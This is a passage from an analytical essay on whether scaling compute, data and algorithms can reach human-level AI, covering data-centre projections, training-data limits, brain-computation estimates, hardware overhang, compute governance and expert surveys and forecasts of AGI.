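Construction has roughly kept to the pace this projection requires. According to Epoch AI, the largest computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months after August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100 equivalents to 760,000 by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

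Epoch AI expects the largest site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. The Llama 3.1 run lasted 72 days, which implies that it achieved about 40% of its chips' theoretical speed. At that efficiency, the 2028 site could do about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, or twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. This is between a sixth and a third of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP projected in 2024. At the recent pace of growth, the largest training run would reach the projected figure in another year and a half, so the projection is still plausible, though a company would have to give the whole site to one run.

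No company is known to have trained a model at near the scale that existing sites allow. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. New Carlisle had about 700,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026 and could do a run of that size in three weeks, again at 40% efficiency. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same site could do in about four days. So physical limits on one run don't explain why these models were no larger. Companies also need their chips for experiments and serving users, and a study by Epoch AI found that AI's power demand split roughly equally between those two uses and training.

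### Money, memory and the length of a run

Cost probably limits the largest sites more than engineering does. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, so 6 gigawatts at the same price would cost about $190 billion. In April 2025, Epoch AI estimated a similar cost, $200 billion, for the leading supercomputer of June 2030, with 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

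So far, the leading companies have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute had been growing fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies with a combined fifth of the stock kept growing fourfold a year while the stock tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

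Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. That spending would have to more than double every year to keep the leading companies' compute growing fourfold a year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not expect compute to stop growing suddenly, because even constant spending adds chips every year. According to Epoch AI, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Individual companies can still grow faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

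In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Memory matters most when people use the models, because producing each token requires moving a lot of data but doing little arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so newer chips have eased the memory limit faster than their raw speed suggests.

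Developers have also obtained more training compute by running the same chips for longer. Training time for the largest models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. A company that wants the best model by a given date can start early and train for longer, or wait and use better algorithms and chips. If these improvements together raise effective compute at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length T that ends on a fixed date gets effective compute proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months.

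At recent growth rates, training runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers will then need to add chips faster or accept slower growth. If algorithms improve faster, runs will reach the limit sooner. With a tenfold improvement each year, Ho's best guess, the same formula gives a limit of 4.6 months, and a 2030 run of that length would need about 9 gigawatts instead of 6.

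Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that the trends in compute, investment, data and energy can all continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives why these trends might change are a shift in investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which could speed up progress. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times Grok 4's compute. On Chinchilla's published curve, it would remove about 60% of the remaining reducible error, so returns would still diminish even if the buildout fully succeeded.

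### The stock of human text

Training text could run out before power does. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022, since revised) estimates that the indexed web contains about 4 × 10¹⁴ usable tokens. If datasets keep growing as they have, a single training run will use all of them in about 2028 on the median projection, and very probably by 2032.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text is enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, only a quarter of the 2030 projection. Developers who train smaller models on more text per parameter would run out of text about a year sooner, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is only 12 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

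The stock of training data is less fixed than these dates suggest. Epoch AI estimated that images and video might each add about as much data as text, though nobody knows how much they help with language. Developers can also train on the same text several times or generate new text. Epoch AI calculated that generating a whole training set with a strong model that reasons step by step would roughly double the compute a training run needs. DeepMind went much further with its Go program AlphaGo Zero, using about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the network.

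Generated text works best as training data where a computer can check it. A developer can generate a million proofs and keep only the valid ones, but can't do the same with essays. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) raises the objections that most writing has no objective standard to check against and that generated text lacks the variety of human language. Reasoning models also improved most in checkable subjects, so a shortage of human text would probably widen the gap between those subjects and the rest.

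### Whether a shortage of data would stop progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data limits will slow AI progress but not halt it. The essay considers a scenario in which automated research accelerates itself while the stock of chips grows slowly. It concedes that a lack of good data has already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that data limits might significantly delay the start of the scenario because companies may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

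Once AI systems can match human researchers, Forethought expects two further problems to slow progress. The first is what it calls the *paradigm tax*. Models have learned a lot about the transformer from the millions of explanations and programs people have written about it, but none would exist for a technique that an AI system had just invented. The second is a lack of training data beyond the human level. Developers have improved training data by collecting the best work of human experts, but AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, which would take a lot of compute.

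According to Forethought, both drags slow every step by about the same proportion, so they can't stop the steps from getting shorter. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If a lack of data makes every doubling take 50% longer, that ratio is still 76%. The argument depends on this slowdown staying constant. If the factor by which doublings are slowed grew by about a third with each doubling, the acceleration would disappear.

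There is some reason to expect it to grow, because people can still judge the work of a system that is slightly better than they are, but judging becomes harder as the system pulls ahead. Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That is true in mathematics and software, but much less certain for deciding which research is worth doing.

Forethought also expects the automated researchers to find a learning algorithm as sample-efficient as a person, which would remove most of the need for data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, but Forethought thinks exclusive contracts would overcome most refusals. As evidence that an algorithm developed on computer tasks would also work elsewhere, Forethought notes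 that the transformer spread from text to images and sound, and that one DeepMind program, AlphaZero, learned both chess and Go. These are good examples, but people are less likely to remember algorithms that failed to spread.

The essay's most important concession is that slower growth in training compute could "very plausibly" prevent the acceleration if much of the past improvement in algorithms came from scale-dependent methods. Forethought classifies this as a compute bottleneck, so it falls outside the essay's argument about data. The distinction is fair, but the forecast is still open to the same doubt.

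### How much computation a brain does

Whether a method as good as the human brain's would run on existing chips depends partly on how much computation the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), mainly by counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith assumed that reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

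Carlsmith compared this with other approaches, such as scaling up from the computation that the retina seems to perform. Physics also sets an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be necessary.

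A current AI chip falls within his main range. Based on Epoch AI's shipment figures, the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

| Brain's computation (FLOP a second) | Current chips needed for one brain | Brains that New Carlisle's 700,000 H100 equivalents could match |
|---|---|---|
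| 10¹³ | 1/500 | 140 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1/5 | 1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 20 | 14,000 |

These figures compare only raw speed. Even at the top of the range, matching a brain's speed would take a few racks of machines at most, so a lack of computing speed is unlikely to prevent a brain-like system from running.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a person uses about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years of learning, since 20 years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. That is about a thirtieth of a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale. At 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, the total is about three times that run, but still far below Grok 4's.

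### Why the comparison may mislead

Memory is a much bigger obstacle than speed. If each synapse needs one byte, storing a brain takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A current chip has roughly 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so one brain would fill 500 to 5,000 chips, even if a single chip could do the arithmetic. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites Carlsmith to support the claim that the complexity of leading models is rapidly approaching the brain's. But the largest open models take up around one terabyte, far less than this estimate for the brain. Those models also contain far more facts than any person knows, so the brain may use its synapses inefficiently, or a program may not need to copy them one by one.

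Memory speed is a related difficulty. An H100 can do 2,000 trillion operations a second but read only about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so it is fully busy only if it uses each byte hundreds of times. Language models do this by answering many users at once with the same parameters. If a brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals a second each required reading one byte, matching one brain would take the full memory bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s. A system that keeps learning on the job, with its own parameters, can't easily share those reads among users, so it might be much more expensive to run than you would estimate from its FLOP count.

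Training would also have to run in parallel. A person learns from one experience after another for 20 years. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a single current chip would need about four years to repeat this. Using 1,000 chips would shorten that time only if the method could learn from many experiences at once without losing its efficiency.

Finally, nobody knows what a neuron computes. Some neuroscientists think that the branches of a single neuron do substantial processing themselves, and chemical changes inside cells may matter for learning. Either would raise the estimate. But Carlsmith's method counts the computation needed to reproduce the brain's signals, while a machine only has to do the same tasks, which may take less. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies better than a person with a tiny fraction of the computation estimated for the brain.

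### Byrnes's case for small hardware

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of algorithm than the one behind today's language models. As evidence that such an algorithm exists, he points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thinks learns almost everything with one fairly simple algorithm. People use it for physics, business and programming, none of which existed when it evolved. Since a person learns all this with little data and little computation, Byrnes expects the artificial version to need surprisingly little training compute. A small group could then build it, and it might go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people with very little more research.

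The arithmetic above supports his view. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, Grok 4's training compute would cover about 800 complete 20-year lifetimes. Researchers could test hundreds of designs at full scale with the compute used to train one existing model, which they can't do with language models. This is a good answer to the worry that experiments would hold back the search.

His weakest premise is that the algorithm is simple enough for a small group to find. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for over a century without working out its algorithm. Evolution may also have tuned many starting settings that an artificial version would have to get right, and finding them could take far more compute than a brain uses in a lifetime.

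The history of AI supports the opposite expectation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out Rich Sutton's argument that breakthroughs since the 1950s have more often come from simple algorithms that make good use of growing compute than from building human knowledge into programs. Byrnes can accept most of this, since Sutton recommends a simple general learning algorithm. Byrnes and Sutton differ over how much compute the algorithm needs before it becomes impressive. Genewein and colleagues qualify Sutton's argument in a way that slightly supports Byrnes, pointing out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

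### What past innovations needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett looked at the hardware used and added up the computation in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight 2016 chips. One H100 at 40% efficiency could repeat them in a little over a day.

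Researchers could have made about half of the innovations with only the compute that trained GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips, because a technique for spreading a model over a large cluster has to be run on a large cluster.

Among innovations that used significant computation, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued, the median in 2028 would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware about 1,000 H100s. The leading companies could easily supply that much computation, which is about a 500th of what Grok 4 took, but a typical innovation would be beyond most university groups.

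Barnett's totals include only the experiments reported in the final papers. They leave out failed attempts, the work each paper built on, and the later runs that showed whether a method kept working at scale. The last omission matters most, because a method's advantage can grow with compute, as the transformer's did. The catalogue also excludes post-training and everything closed companies have kept secret. It still shows that people have repeatedly invented important methods on small machines, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have recognised which methods were important without large machines.

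### Falling prices for the same ability

Once a model has reached a given level of ability, the price of using a model at that level falls quickly, as does the training compute needed to match it. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and a 2026 study in which it fell 13-fold on average across reasoning, mathematics and science tests. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

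Better chips explain little of this. Compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so if a price falls tenfold in a year, other causes account for a factor of nearly 7. These include smaller models with the same ability, software that runs them more efficiently, and lower profit margins. Genewein and colleagues therefore forecast with a more cautious fourfold fall a year in the underlying cost. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

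Falling prices are good evidence that existing machines can do much more than their first users got out of them, but not that a new ability would appear first on small machines. Companies usually reached each level of ability with an expensive model, and others then trained on its outputs or copied its methods. The price of using the best model available can rise while the price of any given ability falls.

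### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing capacity that a better method could use at once. Its size depends on how much compute the method needs. A method that needed 10²⁸ FLOP would have to wait for a larger site, but one that could match a person with 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training could use computers that thousands of organisations already own.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. This gap adds to the overhang. If eight chips are enough for one copy, a cluster that trained the model on 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies on the day training finished.

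Most of these chips are already in use, however. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of renting chips had risen by about 30% that year. A company with a better method would have to outbid existing users for chips or stop serving some of its own users. Reassigning chips would take days or weeks for a company with its own data centres, while building a new site takes up to two years.

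People often object that pausing AI development would create an overhang. Suppose governments banned training runs above a certain size for two years, but chip production and research continued. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, it would be nine times as large by the end of the ban. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, they would multiply effective compute by another nine. The first company to train after the ban could then use up to 81 times as much effective compute as before, and progress that would otherwise have come in several steps would reach society all at once.

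The calculation assumes that a ban would change nothing else. Companies buy chips because they expect to train and sell better models, so under a ban they would probably buy fewer, and researchers who couldn't test methods at scale would probably improve them more slowly. A wider ban could also deal with the overhang directly. Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes a regime that would let people keep using existing models but would move large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Each of these measures is harder to enforce than a limit on training runs.

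Better algorithms also make limits on compute less effective. Barnett concluded from his catalogue that caps on research compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips were unlikely to do so in rival countries. In his later paper, he classes continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. A regulator can respond by lowering the compute threshold, but must then monitor many more clusters, including much smaller ones. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks regulating compute would probably fail.

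If a learning method were as efficient as the brain, twenty years of learning would take about a sixteenth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, on Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that much computation in about 18 days, if the learning could run in parallel and the cluster had enough memory. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same learning would take six times the threshold, and the law would cover it.

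## Surveys, expert judgement and forecasts

No experiment can yet show whether current methods will reach human-level ability, so researchers also ask experts what they expect. Most surveys cover *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can do every kind of intellectual work as well as people can. Their definitions of AGI vary widely, and few cover which methods would produce it.

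### Whether scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, around a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

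Journalists often changed the question when they reported the result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up large language models. The quoted wording refers to "current AI approaches", which a respondent could take to mean larger pretraining runs or the whole process of pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning. AAAI finished its study in spring 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old, so many respondents may have been thinking of pretraining.

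"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of opinion. Someone who gave scaling a 20% chance of success could choose that answer without considering scaling a dead end, and could still think it more promising than any other single approach.

The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots. If the AGI questions attracted a share in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. Even with 150 answers, the sampling error would be only about seven percentage points either way, so chance can't explain such a large majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because people with strong views on AGI were probably more likely to choose that topic.

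Selection also affects another result from the survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% of researchers think human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would rely on explicit rules and logic. The figure was 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions, or about a third of all participants.

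Academics have an interest in the answer too, since few universities can afford to train a leading model. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, raise the possibility that scale will start to matter less. If it did, academic research would matter more. This interest doesn't invalidate the 76%, but academics shouldn't be treated as neutral judges of what companies can do.

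AAAI followed the report with video discussions. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the first, in which Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell talked about AGI. Their conversation can't show whether the survey's participants have changed their minds since reasoning models became common.

### Forecasts of when, without how

AI Impacts, a research group that repeatedly surveys AI researchers, has also asked them for dates. In late 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so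 a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap between the two 50% dates must therefore come from the wording of the questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of past predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It counts a system as AGI only if it does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

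The experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 only if it arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gives earlier dates. In July 2026 its community forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general" one, from about 1,900. To count as general, a system must pass several tests, including one in which a robot assembles a complicated model car, so someone who expected language models to improve quickly but robots to improve slowly would give a late date for a general system.

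| Survey | What the system must do | Answer | Method specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published 2025 | Reach AGI, by no particular date | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely | Scaling current approaches |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | None |
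| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests, including a robotics test | 2032 | None |

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are little help in deciding whether current methods have a ceiling, because each one combines several predictions. Two people might both answer 2040, one because she expects current methods to get there once companies have enough chips, and the other because he expects current methods to stall in 2030 and someone to find a better one a few years later. It would be more useful to ask forecasters for the chance of AGI by 2040 if leading models are still transformers made by pretraining and reinforcement learning. Comparing that with their unconditional answer would show how much they were relying on new methods.

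### How past forecasts have fared

Experts have recently underestimated how well AI would do on specific tests. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put it at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores.

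The errors seem to have continued. The Institute found in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In 2022, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on this question, despite their good record on other subjects.

Forecasts of general ability have also moved sharply. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts found a median date of 2060 for machines that could do every task. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median was 2047. Researchers who understood where their field was heading would not have needed to bring their forecast forward by 13 years after one year of news.

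Experts have also greatly overestimated future progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. According to AAAI's report, the field went through several "winters" because researchers had promised too much, and the experience taught them to avoid speculating about the future.

Forecasters have expected AI to pass particular tests later than it did, and developers can train their models to do well on such tests. Simon predicted too early a date for AI that could do everything. The recent record is therefore a good reason to expect models to pass the next difficult benchmark earlier than the median forecast, but a weaker reason to expect AGI earlier, because the last occupation or skill that AI masters may be hard to test and train for.

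### What expert panels concluded in 2026

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) assesses the field every five years and published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, in November 2026. The first of its main conclusions listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling, meaning ever more compute and data, produced the chief advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints" that are shifting work towards reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel also thinks that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

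This sounds like the opposite of another Stanford publication from the same year. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* gives the AI Index's verdict that AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing". One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, on which the best score rose from 60% to near 100% in a year. (The example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training.)

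Both conclusions can be right, because the AI Index is about what finished models can do, while AI100's conclusion is about one way of improving them.

AI100 probably makes the constraints sound closer than they are, given Epoch AI's projections for text and the unused capacity of existing sites. The panel's point about cost is better supported, because spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy.

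AI100 and AAAI also aren't fully independent. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired AI100's panel of 12 and sat on AAAI's panel of 24. Peter Norvig served on AI100's panel and contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

Genewein and colleagues look further ahead than either panel. They suppose that human-level AI already exists and ask how it could become *superintelligence*, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They see four paths to it:

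- scaling up human-level systems
- a shift to a new paradigm
- large groups of cooperating AI agents
- AI systems that improve themselves

Several of these could happen at once. For example, a shortage that held back larger training runs might not hold back a new paradigm that used less data.

The first friction in scaling is diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether exponential growth in compute will make ability grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between. They are more hopeful about data, and think developers may get past a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world.

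Self-improvement would also slow eventually, as growth does in any finite system. Genewein and colleagues say that when this would happen is an open research question, because AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

Their estimate of growth in compute shows where they differ from AI100. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, which would increase effective compute a thousandfold in three years. If compute is already too expensive, as the AI100 panel thinks, spending may not keep growing that fast. With no growth in spending, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 90-fold over three years. Even this may be too high, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that algorithms improve more slowly when compute stops growing.

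The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the least committal, since its four scenarios for 2030 cover both AI100's warning and Genewein and colleagues' thousandfold increase. That breadth is useful because it means none of these outcomes was too implausible to include.

### What the builders say, and what they stand to gain

The heads of the leading companies have been much more confident than AAAI's respondents. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AGI "could come as early as 2026". It also pointed out that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy. Amodei's prediction is hard to prove wrong, because "could come as early as 2026" is compatible with almost any date after 2025.

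By September 2026 both Amodei and Altman were talking about the risk of AI progress going too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI. Neither would have much reason to call for pacing if he expected current methods to stall soon.

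Their interests here are harder to judge. A slower pace would reduce both companies' sales. But a warning that a product is becoming dangerously capable also signals to investors that it is capable, and an agreement to slow down may protect companies that are already ahead.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He described 2012 to 2020 as an earlier age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do, and thought their most basic weakness was that they generalise much worse than people. He was still quite optimistic that a better approach would be found, and expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years.

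Sutskever has a commercial reason to hold this view. His company had raised about $3 billion, far less than OpenAI or Anthropic can spend, so it can compete only if ideas matter more than scale. Yann LeCun told AFP that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and has since founded a company to build an alternative.

Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make any of them wrong, but their most informative statements are the ones that go against that interest. Sutskever accepted that a hundredfold increase in scale would still make a difference. Amodei admitted in 2024 that he was not certain scaling laws would continue to hold.

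Events since the interview partly support Sutskever. Anthropic improved its pretraining in 2026 mostly without enormous training runs, as one would expect from research on big computers. But the improvements came from refining the recipe he doubted, and there is no public evidence that anyone has found the kind of learning he is looking for.

### How much of the disagreement is real

One person could agree with most of these statements. Suppose an expert thinks scaling alone has a 20% chance of ever producing AGI, and that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by some method before 2100. She would be among AAAI's 76%, and her 80% would match the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. At least 60 points of that 80% would have to come from something other than scaling alone. She could also agree with Altman and Amodei that progress over the next few years may be dangerously fast.

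People also mean different things by a new method. The Decoder reports that AAAI's researchers identified fundamental shortcomings in current architectures, including weak long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. Genewein and colleagues list similar shortcomings, but they count fixing them as developing the current paradigm. The two groups nearly agree about what is missing but differ over whether adding it would mean leaving current methods behind.

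The targets also differ. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which makes it much better suited to training with checkable rewards than the work of a judge or a therapist. OpenAI could meet its target while most occupations still needed people, so the dates of 2028 and 2050 don't contradict each other.

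Some of the disagreement is real, though. The Metaculus forecast for general AI is about 15 years earlier than the superforecasters' date, even though its target includes a robotics test and theirs involves no physical work. The superforecasters' target is more demanding intellectually, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Forecasters also seem to disagree about how quickly developers can get from systems that do well on tests to systems that can do whole jobs.

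The other real disagreement is about how long it would take to find what current methods lack. Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years is one of the few to address this directly, and its range is wide. Someone who expects automated researchers to shorten the search will give a much earlier date for AGI than someone who expects such systems mostly to refine existing methods, even if both agree on what is missing.
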